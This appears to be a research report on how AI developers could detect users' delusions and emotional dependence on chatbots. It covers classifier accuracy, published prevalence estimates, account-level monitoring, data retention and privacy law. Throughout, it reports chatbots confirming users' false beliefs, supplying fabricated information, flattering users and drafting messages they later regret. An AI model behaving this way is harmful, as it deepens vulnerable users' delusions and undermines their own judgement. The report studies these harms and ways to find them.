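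A classifier can be much less precise for some groups of users than for others. If the false-positive rate in the earlier example were 0.1% for English speakers but 0.5% for speakers of another language, precision would be 40% for the first group and 12% for the second. An average over all users would hide this difference, especially if most of the test conversations were in English.

### A cheap filter and a closer reading

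A classifier with low precision can still be useful, because a developer can review the messages it flags. When the Stanford researchers checked for suicide and violence this way, they had 214 messages to read instead of 391,562.

On a larger scale, a stronger model could do the second reading. The classifier with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags about 8.5 million of 800 million users. If the stronger model upheld 90% of the correct flags and 2% of the false ones, it would pass on 478,800 affected users and about 160,000 unaffected ones, raising precision from 6% to 75%. These rates are invented, but they show that neither stage has to be extraordinarily accurate.

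The calculation assumes that the stronger model makes different mistakes from the filter. But if the filter wrongly flags a novelist's conversation about a prophet character, the stronger model may well make the same mistake, since both models process the same text and were trained on similar writing. If the stronger model wrongly confirmed 20% of the false flags instead of 2%, precision would be only 23%.

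Nguyen and colleagues found that letting a model reason before it answered raised its average F1 by only about 0.01, and that a majority vote among three models didn't consistently beat the best one. This suggests that a closer reading will probably help more if it adds new information, such as the start of the conversation or the user's other chats, than if it spends longer on the same few messages.

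A large developer could afford the computing. At the price of Anthropic's Clio run, about $49 per 100,000 conversations, analyzing 20 conversations from each of the 8.5 million flagged users would cost about $84,000. Reading very long chats carefully would cost more, perhaps many times more, but still far less than employing people to do it.

If staff spent ten minutes on each of the roughly 640,000 users left after the second stage, the review would take about 106,000 hours, or a 35-hour week for some 3,000 people. Without the stronger model in between, it would take more than 40,000 people. Ten minutes is probably too short to review a delusional spiral. The longest conversation in the Stanford collection has 5,067 messages, and a reviewer who saw only the last few might miss how the belief began.

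Reading flagged chats more closely also intrudes on people's privacy. Even at 75% precision, strangers would in a single week read the private conversations of about 160,000 people with no sign of psychosis or mania. A developer could reduce that number by raising the threshold, but would then miss more of the people it is trying to find.

The missed cases are also difficult to study. In this example the filter misses 28,000 affected users, so their conversations never reach the stronger model or the reviewers. A developer could look for these users in a random sample of the accounts the filter didn't flag, but it would have to read an average of about 28,000 accounts to find one.

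## What large-scale analysis says about populations and about one user

OpenAI and Anthropic have published counts of worrying signs in their traffic. OpenAI counted users and messages over a week, while Anthropic counted conversations, so their figures measure different things.

### OpenAI's weekly estimates

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how often three kinds of warning sign appear among people who use ChatGPT in a given week:

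| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit signs) |

Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converts these shares into numbers of users. With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million. Some users fall into more than one of the three risk groups, so the total could be anywhere from 1.2 million to just under 3 million.

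The two columns also give a rough estimate of how many of an affected user's messages show these signs in a week. If people with signs of psychosis or mania sent as many messages as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages would show those signs (0.01 ÷ 0.07). For attachment, it would be one in five. These users may well send more messages than average, and at five times the average the first figure would drop to one in 35. The estimates are too heavily rounded to give exact shares, but OpenAI's classifiers evidently don't flag most of what these users write.

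A weekly share also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. If the same users show signs of psychosis or mania every week, the annual figure is still 0.07%. If each week's cases were a separate random draw from the same group of regular users, about 3.6% of them would show signs at least once a year. A small group with lasting problems would need a different kind of help from a large group with brief ones. OpenAI could distinguish between these possibilities by linking users' records across weeks, but it published only the weekly figures.

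OpenAI calls the estimates an initial analysis. It warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change the count of something so rare, and that the numbers may change significantly as its definitions, methods and users change. Later measurements may not be directly comparable with these. OpenAI could make them easier to compare by running its old and new classifiers side by side for a while, which would show how much of any change came from the classifier.

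The figures also don't show how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Platformer points out that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are unwell for reasons other than using it.

Platformer hoped for updated data within six months to a year, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), from February, still uses the October figures for attachment. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), from May, gives test results for new safeguards but no new estimate of how many users need them.

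### Anthropic's 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues examined about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 for signs of "disempowerment". They define people as disempowered when their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what a person truly values, so they mostly rated the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to a doctor who controls a patient's prescriptions and could therefore override the patient's wishes, whether or not the doctor ever does.

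The analysis had four steps:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, did the first screening. Besides irrelevant conversations, it removed those in which the user had malicious aims, because the researchers do not want a chatbot to empower people to do harm.
2. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the remaining conversations for distortion of beliefs, value judgements and actions. It also rated four factors that might make distortion more likely: attachment, reliance, vulnerability and treating Claude as an authority.
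3. Opus wrote a structured summary of what the user and Claude did in the conversations that showed any of these patterns.
4. Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying conversations in groups, sorted and described the summaries, with made-up quotations in place of the users' own words.

The first step, a screen for malicious intent, may have removed some of the most serious cases. It could easily have discarded a conversation like that of the Stanford participant who wanted to avenge his AI girlfriend.

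Anthropic gives the following rates in its own summary of the study:

| Pattern rated "severe" | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential to distort value judgements | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential to distort actions | 1 in 6,000 |
| User vulnerability | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance or dependency | 1 in 2,500 |
| Treating Claude as an authority | 1 in 3,900 |

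The first rate, 0.076%, measures something different from OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis or mania, and the closeness of the two figures is a coincidence. OpenAI counted users who showed symptoms, regardless of how ChatGPT replied. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which Claude confirmed a delusional belief or supplied fabricated information. A deluded user whom the chatbot gently contradicted would therefore be included only in OpenAI's count, while a user without symptoms who received invented facts could be included only in Sharma and colleagues' count.

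The rate also can't be converted into a number of people. It amounts to about 1,140 conversations, which might come from 1,140 users or from 100 users with about 11 conversations each.

Rates varied greatly by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, as did roughly 5% of those on health or on society and culture. For software development, which made up about 40% of the traffic, the rate was below 1%. The average for the whole service therefore depends heavily on how many programmers use it. More programmers would lower Claude's average without making anyone else safer, and a companion app running on the same model would probably have a much higher average.

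Over the course of a conversation, distortion of beliefs usually escalated as users built on each confirmation they received. One group of users came to see themselves as prophets, time-travellers or "Galactic Commanders". Distortion of value judgements and actions was more often stable, because users kept coming back with the next decision. A monitor can see escalation by reading one long conversation, but might miss a series of decisions spread over many short ones.

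### Potential and actual harm

Opus also looked for signs that harm had happened in conversations with moderate or severe potential for it. It found signs that users had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of all conversations, or about 720. Some of these users had ended relationships, moved home or confronted supposed conspirators, and most still held the belief. In another 0.018%, about 270, users appeared to have acted against their own values. Typically they had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

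Anthropic describes this as reasonable evidence, not confirmation. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, because many people never return to tell the chatbot what happened next, and those who still believe something false can't report that it is false. That is plausible, but conversations flagged by mistake would make the measured rates too high. The researchers' margin of error for false beliefs, 0.045% to 0.052%, accounts only for chance variation in which conversations they sampled. If their process wrongly flagged one conversation in 5,000, about 300 of the 720 flagged conversations would be mistakes.

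### What users rated highly

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations too briefly to study trends, so the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025, which the company keeps for longer. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

The rise came at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. However, it took several months, whereas a new model alone would presumably have caused a sudden jump. Personal topics also became more common among the rated conversations, but this doesn't fully explain the rise, because rates went up within those topics too. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

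The mix of people giving ratings may also have changed as the models improved. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations one month, including 400 complaints about simple mistakes and 20 conversations with worrying content. A year later the model makes fewer mistakes, and users send only 100 such complaints. If nothing else changes, the share of worrying conversations rises from 2% to 2.9%. Sharma and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations, so the trend is weak evidence that Claude became more harmful.

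Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion above average, whichever of the three kinds of distortion was involved. Approval fell below average where users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted value judgements that weren't their own, but it stayed above average where they seemed to have adopted a false belief. A developer that looked for harm in conversations rated thumbs-down would therefore find cases such as regretted text messages but miss most of the false beliefs.

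Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious reply. Still, if they had found this behaviour unpleasant at the time, they would probably have given these conversations lower ratings.

The researchers also tested whether a preference model, a program used in training to predict which replies people will prefer, rewards distortion. They wrote 360 test conversations designed to get Claude to take over a user's judgement, and generated 32 replies to each. They then selected the reply the preference model scored highest from larger and larger sets. This barely changed how often the selected reply was disempowering. The preference model did not reward the behaviour as strongly as users' ratings would suggest, but it didn't discourage it either.

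### Why the study cannot find a person in trouble

For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues judged each conversation separately. This limits even the ratings, because some of their definitions describe habits. A "severe" rating requires a user to outsource moral judgement "systematically" or hand over many decisions in several areas of life. Someone who asks Claude to make one decision in each of 40 conversations might be rated "mild" 40 times.

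The researchers also couldn't look up the user behind a worrying conversation, because Anthropic chose to have Clio discard any group with too few accounts. According to Tamkin and colleagues, the company turns off this minimum when it uses Clio to enforce its rules, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Staff used Clio this way to find a network of accounts that were producing keywords for search-engine spam. None of the conversations broke the rules individually, but together they revealed a coordinated operation, and Anthropic removed the accounts.

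The spammers stood out because many accounts were asking for nearly the same thing. A dependent user asks about many things from one account, so software that groups conversations by similarity would spread that user's conversations across topics such as recipes, work emails and family arguments. To find the user, the developer would have to group conversations by account.

### A month in one account

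Suppose a classifier scores each chat from 0 to 10 for signs of dependence and flags any score of 7 or more. A man has 60 chats in a month. In one he asks for a polite excuse to miss his brother's birthday, and in another he asks which of two flats to rent. Later he asks whether to answer a friend's message, and the chatbot replies that he deserves some peace. Each of these requests is normal. By the end of the month, he asks the chatbot what to eat before checking what food he has, and it has written excuses to everyone who invited him anywhere.

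| Week | Chats | Chats scoring 4 to 6 | Chats begun between midnight and 5 a.m. | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 15 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 15 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 |

None of his chats reaches 7, so a monitor that scores each chat separately never flags him. Lowering the threshold to 4 would not help much. If 2% of an ordinary user's chats score 4 or higher, one who has 60 chats a month has a 70% chance of at least one flag that month (1 − 0.98⁶⁰), and the developer would flag most of its regular customers.

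Counting the middling scores works better. Suppose the monitor flags an account once it has eight chats scoring 4 or more in a month. If an ordinary user's chats were independent, only about one user in 40,000 would reach eight by chance. The man in the example reaches eight in the third week.

Real chats are not independent, so the rule would flag many more harmless users than that. A woman planning her wedding might ask the chatbot to settle something every night for a month, and her scores would climb as the day approached. Comparing her with her own earlier months wouldn't clear her, since her behaviour has changed. Someone who read both accounts could probably tell them apart quickly, because she is inviting people and he is avoiding them. The count can therefore select accounts for closer reading, which has to cover the whole month.

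Anthropic wrote in its summary of the study that its safeguards "operate primarily at the individual exchange level" and may miss patterns that emerge over time. It suggested that analyzing data by user rather than by exchange could help it build safeguards for sustained patterns.

### Memory and separate accounts

A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations could do some of this analysis itself. Johannes Heidecke, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, told Platformer that he wanted ChatGPT to use its memory of past conversations to understand how and why someone is struggling.

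The safety summaries that OpenAI described in May 2026 are a narrow version of this idea. A model trained for the task writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In tests that spread the warning signs over several conversations, the summaries and related training improved safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 39% improvement could mean a rise from 50% to about 70%, or from 10% to 14%.

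In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some evidently contained errors. An error could do more damage in a summary than in a single flag. If a summary wrongly recorded that a novelist had threatened his neighbour, it would still be used in later chats that contained nothing to show that the neighbour was a character. Deleting the summaries after a while limits this damage, but it also makes slow changes harder to detect. OpenAI mentions biology and cybersecurity as the next areas for the summaries, not dependence or delusion.

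Some users build a memory for the chatbot themselves. Sharma and colleagues found people who kept "memory files" for a romantic partner they had created in Claude, which recorded anniversaries and a shared history. These files served the same purpose as the rituals that Moore and colleagues recorded. When a user pastes the history of the relationship into a chat, a monitor that reads only that conversation gets months of evidence. Users don't need to paste anything when the product has built-in memory, so a single transcript may reveal less as products improve.

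Account-level monitoring also treats each account as one person. Two people who share a login could look like one user with erratic moods. If someone opens a second account, the count starts again at zero. Many people also use more than one company's chatbot. In one of the groups that Sharma and colleagues describe, users with grandiose beliefs often cited answers from other companies' chatbots as further confirmation. Each company would see only its own part of these conversations. Pooling their records would show them the rest, but it would mean exchanging lists of customers who seem to be mentally ill.

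### The cost of reading everything

Sharma and colleagues illustrate their rates with a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day. Clio costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations, so running it once on every conversation would cost about $49,000 a day, or $18 million a year.

Rereading each user's last 30 days of conversations every day would multiply the cost of monitoring by 30, to more than $500 million a year. A developer can avoid most of this cost by summarising each conversation once and rereading only the summaries. If a summary is a fiftieth of the length of the original, rereading the last 30 days of summaries every day adds 60% to the basic cost, for a total of about $29 million a year. These figures are rough because prices change, and very long conversations, which matter most here, cost more than average to read.

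Summaries save money by leaving things out, and weak signals are easy to lose. A summary of the man's first chat might include his request for help with a message to his brother but omit that he was getting out of a birthday party. To keep details like that, the developer has to decide in advance which ones to record. If it later learns of another warning sign, it can't look for that sign in old summaries, and it may already have deleted the conversations.

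### Following people over time

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether account-level monitoring can identify people who later become dependent or deluded. The closest work from a developer is the OpenAI and MIT study of heavy voice users, which could measure changes in how they talked to ChatGPT over three months but could not show what happened to them.

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed people for longer but used surveys instead of logs. In August 2024, 149 adults finished a five-week experiment in which some of them talked to a chatbot about social and emotional matters for at least ten minutes a day. They also answered questions about whether they used AI to escape problems, for company, for entertainment or for practical reasons. A year later, 114 of them completed a questionnaire on problematic use, meaning use that a person finds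 hard to control and that interferes with the rest of their life.

People with stronger motives of any kind in 2024 reported more problematic use in 2025. The correlation for overall motivation was 0.55, which accounts for about 30% of the variation in problematic use. Mental health conditions, loneliness and impulsivity at the start did not reliably predict problematic use, though the sample was too small to rule out modest effects. Being in the group that talked to a chatbot every day also made no detectable difference.

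The most useful result for a developer is that using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties accounted for about 60% of the link between overall motivation and later problems, while frequency of use accounted for 18%. Suh and colleagues caution that these percentages are unstable in such a small sample. They argue that logs may not show a user's motives, but that a developer can infer what someone uses the chatbot for and should watch for a drift towards emotional use. If they are right, a developer that ranked users only by hours would miss some people at risk.

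Purpose may not matter so much more than amount. The frequency scale stopped at "multiple times per day", so it couldn't distinguish three quick questions from the ten hours a day that Allan Brooks spent with ChatGPT. A log would measure the amount of use far better. The questionnaire on problematic use was also adapted from a scale that asks about turning to ChatGPT to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which is nearly the same as using it to manage feelings. Some of the link between problematic use and managing feelings may therefore come from asking similar questions twice.

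The researchers also asked about emotional use only in 2025, at the same time as problems, so they can't show which came first or whether anyone's emotional use changed over time. Serious problems were also rare, with only seven of the 114 participants scoring above the midpoint of the scale. People who dropped out were more likely to have reported a mental health condition at the start (74%, against 47% of those who stayed).

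In a better test, volunteers would share their logs and answer regular questionnaires, and researchers would check whether signals in one month's chats predict the next month's answers. This would require a great many volunteers, because OpenAI estimates that 10,000 randomly chosen weekly users would include only about 15 with heightened attachment and seven with signs of psychosis or mania. Recruiting heavy users would probably raise those numbers, but the results might not apply to other users.

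## Conversations the developer cannot or may not read

A developer can follow an account over months only if it still has the conversations and its own rules let it examine them. OpenAI usually has the text of ordinary ChatGPT chats. But many people use the same models through an employer's account, a bank's website or a companion app, and OpenAI may keep those conversations for only a month or not at all.

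Businesses connect their own software to a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets the software send text to the developer's servers and receive a reply. The table shows what the model's developer holds in each case and who else might be able to read the conversations.

| Channel | What the model's developer holds | Who else might be able to look |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, ordinary chat | Full text until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Nobody |
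| ChatGPT, temporary chat | Possibly a copy for up to 30 days | Nobody |
| Claude, consumer account | Full text, for a period that depends on the user's settings | Nobody |
| Business account | Full text, usually for as long as the employer chooses | The employer |
| OpenAI's API, default terms | Full text for up to 30 days | The app builder |
| API with zero data retention | Little or nothing after the reply, with exceptions | The app builder |
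| Anthropic's most capable models through Amazon's or Google's cloud | By default, 30 days of text, which stays with the cloud company | The app builder |
| Companion app on another firm's model | Whatever the app's API terms allow | The companion company |
| Encrypted chat service | Nothing readable | Nobody |
| Open-weight model on a rented server | Nothing | The app builder, perhaps the server's owner |
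| Open-weight model on the user's own computer | Nothing | Nobody |

### How long the text lasts

OpenAI does not offer zero data retention for consumer accounts (Free, Go, Plus and Pro), according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Allan Brooks used ChatGPT directly, so zero data retention is probably not why OpenAI failed to notice him.

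Anthropic keeps consumers' Claude chats for 30 days if they don't let it train on them and up to five years if they do, according to a third-party summary, BAA Atlas' *Does Claude train on your data?*. It can keep flagged text for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. An older Anthropic document, *Data input controls and audit*, gives a retention period of seven years for the classifiers' scores. Under terms like these, a developer could still have a record that it flagged someone long after it had deleted the conversation.

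OpenAI's *Your data* sets out the terms for its API. By default OpenAI keeps "abuse monitoring logs", which can contain prompts, replies and classifier results, for up to 30 days. A business that wants less can apply for zero data retention. OpenAI and Anthropic both decide who gets it, and both make exceptions:

- OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, so that staff can check them.
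- OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models, after written notice, to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". Staff may then read what its classifiers flag.
- Some of OpenAI's features can store text anyway. A business that uses the one for saved conversations may leave the history on OpenAI's servers until someone deletes it.
- Anthropic may store text to comply with the law or combat misuse, and it keeps the results of its safety classifiers.

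In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero retention as a standard option for its most capable models, beginning with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the company keeps prompts to these models and their replies for 30 days because some attacks can be detected only across many requests. By default no employee can read this text. A small group of approved reviewers can open anything the automated systems flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic's *Covered Models* adds that eligible customers can still get zero retention for some of these models while the company introduces a replacement.

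Anthropic's examples of misuse that tends to become visible only across many requests are espionage, extortion and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Dependence tends to follow the same pattern, so Anthropic's argument would justify looking for it too.

### What a live check can still judge

Live checks still run under zero retention. Anthropic's real-time classifiers examine all traffic, including traffic from customers with the temporary exemption. In August 2026, OpenAI said its existing checks for zero-retention customers judge each interaction individually.

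However, an app has to resend the earlier conversation with each new message, so a live check on the 200th message of a long chat could read the whole conversation so far before the developer discards it. Even with zero retention, a developer may therefore be able to detect a delusion that grows within one conversation.

The check can only examine what the app sends. To save money, an app might drop old messages or replace them with a summary. The request also need not include the time of each message, so a check might miss that someone has been typing all night. It normally includes nothing from the user's other chats. The man who used 60 short chats to avoid his family and friends would generate 60 separate requests, none of them alarming, and a company that kept no text could not combine them afterward.

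A company could store a user code, the date and a dependence score for every chat instead of its text. It could then still count how many middling scores the man received in a month. Anthropic already keeps classifier results for zero-retention customers. OpenAI's zero retention removes customers' content from its logs, but its terms do not make clear whether classifier results stay there.

A record of scores has serious limits once the chats are gone. Anthropic keeps results to enforce its usage policy, and nothing in its terms suggests that they include a score for dependence. Nobody could reread the chats to distinguish the man from the woman planning her wedding. If researchers later found a better warning sign, the company could not check the old chats for it.

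If a company keeps text for a fixed period, its logs may contain all of a short episode but only part of a longer one. Brooks's spiral took about three weeks, so a 30-day log could hold all of it. BAA Atlas lists a seven-day retention period for Anthropic's ordinary API logs, which would hold about a third of it. Neither period would cover the whole of a dependence that grows over several months.

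### Scanning text that the customer keeps

Both companies have designed systems that look for patterns over time while the customer controls the text. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes one called Private Safety Processing. The conversations stay on the customer's servers, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI's software examines related conversations together and sends OpenAI a category and a severity, but not the text. The customer gets a fuller alert and can share details to appeal.

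Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system. Its software checks a moving window of recent traffic for serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen passwords. The traffic can be stored in the customer's own cloud account, and any flags go to the customer, so no Anthropic employee has to read anything.

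Software can still read the text that these systems keep from employees. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that a program has to decrypt the text to scan it, wherever the text is stored. It also found that neither company had published an independent audit of its design. OpenAI has since produced a technical white paper, which is useful but not independent.

The same system could in principle count signs of dependence over several weeks. Deciding who should receive the result is harder. An employee might confide in Claude through a work account, and if the system looked for delusions, the employer would learn under Anthropic's arrangement that the employee might be psychotic. The employee might reasonably prefer that a stranger at Anthropic find out instead of the employer. OpenAI's version has a similar problem because the customer receives the fuller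 alert.

A company that sells companion chatbots would have a different, financial reason not to act well on such a flag, because someone who talks to its chatbot for six hours a day may be one of its most loyal subscribers.

### Apps built on someone else's model

The company behind a companion app could see much more than the model's developer. It could keep the full chat history, the time of each message, and the notes that let the character remember a user's birthday. It could also see payments, cancelled subscriptions and returns after a week away. These are some of the records a monitor would most need when a user has formed a relationship with the character.

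The developer may not know how many people are talking. All of an app's requests can arrive under the app's own account, so a million users can look like one customer. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for app builders, recommends that they attach a stable code for each user but does not require it. The codes do not carry over automatically between OpenAI's text and live voice services, so someone who uses both could look like two people unless the builder passes the same code to both services.

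OpenAI uses the codes so it can block one user instead of the whole app. The guide says that OpenAI may currently block individual users for suspicious biological or chemical activity, and that it cannot unblock an individual code. A permanent block may be sensible for someone trying to make a pathogen, but it would be a terrible response to attachment, since Replika's users were distraught over a much smaller change.

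OpenAI's terms do not clearly require app builders to look for harmful relationships. Customers with zero retention must ensure that their users follow OpenAI's policies, and must comply with any legal duties to moderate and report content. A builder could read this as a duty to watch for users who misuse the model, which would not include someone who falls in love with a character and stops seeing friends.

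OpenAI could close the gap left by zero retention without reading more text itself. Since it has to approve every customer that wants zero retention, it could ask applicants whether they offer companionship or emotional support. It could require those that do to run their own monitor and show that it works. A dishonest applicant might avoid this requirement, but it would have to lie on the form to do so. Customers that don't offer these services, such as a bank or a law firm, wouldn't need a monitor.

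### Encrypted chats and downloaded models

A company that runs an encrypted messaging app can deliver messages without understanding them, but a chatbot company's model has to process the words. Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025) notes that the chatbot provider is often one of the endpoints. Encrypting a message on its way to OpenAI would therefore not prevent OpenAI from reading it on arrival.

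A company can partly solve this by running the model in a hardware-protected area of the server. The user's device can first check which software is running there, then send an encrypted message that only that area can decrypt. The protected area also encrypts the model's reply before sending it out. Axios mentions Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs queries on Apple's servers, as a partial solution of this kind.

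A live classifier could run in the same protected area and soften a reply or suggest a break without revealing anything to the company, so encryption does not rule out all monitoring. But the company could no longer scan stored chats freely, read a flagged one or find out what its classifier was getting wrong.

In November 2025 OpenAI said it planned to encrypt ChatGPT messages so that even its own staff could not read them. Automated systems would look for safety problems, and only serious misuse and critical risks might reach a human reviewer. Its examples were threats to someone's life, plans to harm others and cybersecurity threats. Brooks's delusion was about mathematics, so under these plans someone like him could spend three weeks in a delusional spiral without meeting the standard for human review.

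Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot read their conversations with it or withdraw the model. A companion company that runs the model on a rented server can still monitor its users, but nobody else can monitor the conversations of someone who runs it at home.

The developer can test such a model before releasing it, and outsiders can test it too. Moore and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen models without needing any logs from the company. But anyone who downloads such a model can retrain it or write a system prompt that tells it to be a devoted lover, so test results for the released model may not apply to the version someone is talking to.

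### The case for leaving text unread

Businesses mostly want zero retention for reasons unrelated to chatbot relationships. Anthropic's customers told the company that strict rules govern who may see legally privileged material, drug-safety reports and information that could move a share price. Some customers would have to notify all their own clients before a new supplier could hold the data. A rule that exposed all this data to Anthropic to find the occasional employee attached to a chatbot would be hard to defend.

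Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids companies from processing data about a person's health unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the article also covers information that reveals sensitive facts only indirectly. A label such as "possible mania" on a user's account would therefore probably count as health data, even if the label was wrong or no doctor had examined the user.

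Another exception covers vital interests, but only when the person is physically or legally unable to consent. It might apply to someone unconscious after an overdose, but it would be hard to apply to a man who is becoming more attached to a chatbot and is able to answer a question about consent.

A developer can reduce the problem by scoring the model's words instead of the user's. It can then record that a chatbot agrees with everything without recording a judgment about the user's health, such as possible psychosis. The model's replies can still reveal something about the user, for example by mentioning their medication. But the classifiers for agreement and flattery that Adler ran on Brooks's chats raise fewer legal questions than a classifier for psychosis would.

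HIPAA, the main US federal law on medical privacy, generally covers healthcare providers, insurers and the firms that handle records for them. It usually does not cover what someone tells a consumer chatbot about an illness. OpenAI and Anthropic sign special agreements with healthcare customers, so the same message can have more protection in a hospital's app than in the patient's own ChatGPT account.

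Courts can also override a company's promise to delete conversations. In May 2025 a federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations for the copyright case that The New York Times and others had brought against it. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered chats, including those users had deleted, from Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts and ordinary API customers. It did not cover Enterprise or Edu accounts, or API customers with zero retention.

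The order stopped applying to new conversations on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI still held some data from April to September when it updated the page that October. Only a small legal and security team could open it, and only to meet legal obligations. The period includes the weeks of Brooks's spiral and the update that made GPT-4o more flattering. OpenAI may therefore have preserved conversations that would be very useful to researchers, including ones that users tried to delete, without being allowed to study them.

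The newspapers also asked for existing logs, first 1.4 billion conversations and then a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats. In January 2026 a district judge upheld the order to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports. In March a magistrate judge told OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs of ChatGPT's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

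Removing names offers limited protection when a conversation recounts someone's life. A neighbour may easily recognise a user who describes her divorce, her town and her unusual job. The court limited this risk by restricting who could read the logs. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes the judge's view that the earlier ruling had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance.

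Deleting conversations brings legal trouble too. *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* (Moreno, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting logs. OpenAI denied violating the preservation order. Two ChatGPT users have also filed a proposed class action accusing the company of letting "strangers" at outside firms review millions of conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Any programme of human review would invite similar allegations.

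Some evidence suggests that data retention drives customers away. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5 after Anthropic began requiring data retention, and that the ARC Prize Foundation refused to run its verified tests because it did not want to expose its private questions. But lonely people may not react the same way, since their worries differ from those of an organisation protecting trade secrets.

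The evidence about individuals is weaker. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* reports that one angry post drew more than a million views when ChatGPT users learned about the preservation order. ChatGPT still gained about 300 million weekly users between that spring and October, so the order evidently didn't cause a mass departure. But it could have made some people more guarded without reducing the user count, since someone who stops mentioning suicide but keeps asking for recipes is still a weekly user.

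### Monitoring without reading

A classifier could run on the user's phone or computer and examine chats that never reach the developer in readable form. It could show the user a private message, such as a note that he has been talking for nine hours, without alerting an employer or a company. The model would have to be small enough for the device, whereas the classifiers in the Stanford and Claude studies were much larger models on company servers. A user who resents the messages could remove the software, and someone running an open-weight model at home might never install it.

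If the device reports its findings to the company, it becomes another way to read the conversation. There is an old survey technique that helps with totals. Each week, the device tosses a virtual coin. On heads it reports honestly whether its classifier has flagged the user. On tails it tosses again and reports yes or no at random. If the true share of flagged users is p, the expected share of yes answers is:

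share of yes answers = ¼ + p ÷ 2

The developer can estimate p by subtracting a quarter from the share of yes answers and doubling the result. It learns very little about any one person, since nearly all the yes answers come from the coin when p is small.

The method needs many users. The standard error of the estimate is about 0.87 ÷ √n for n users. With 800 million users, it would be about 0.003 percentage points, small enough to measure a rate of 0.07%. A companion app with a million users would have an error of about 0.087 points, larger than the rate itself. Repeated reports also weaken the privacy protection by making it easier to tell which devices have flags. Over a year of fresh weekly reports, a device that always has a flag would report yes about 39 times out of 52, and one that never has a flag would do so only about 13 times. To protect its users, a company would have to limit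 how often each device reported.

Every mistake the classifier makes also affects the aggregate results, and the developer can't open a few chats to see what went wrong. The developer could use the totals to notice that a new model had made things worse, but couldn't use them to help any particular user, as is also the case with Anthropic's Clio.

Consent avoids many of these problems. Users could choose account-level monitoring when they sign up, much as some people with bipolar disorder decide in advance what their families should do if they become manic. Someone who has already had one spiral might want this. But people who expect no trouble have little reason to choose it, so the monitor would probably miss many first episodes.

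Under the GDPR, a person can also withdraw consent at any time. A user who becomes convinced that the company wants to silence his chatbot is likely to withdraw it just when monitoring becomes useful. The company could tell him at the start that monitoring will continue for a few days after he withdraws consent, but it is doubtful that European law would allow that delay for health data.

### How much harm lies out of sight

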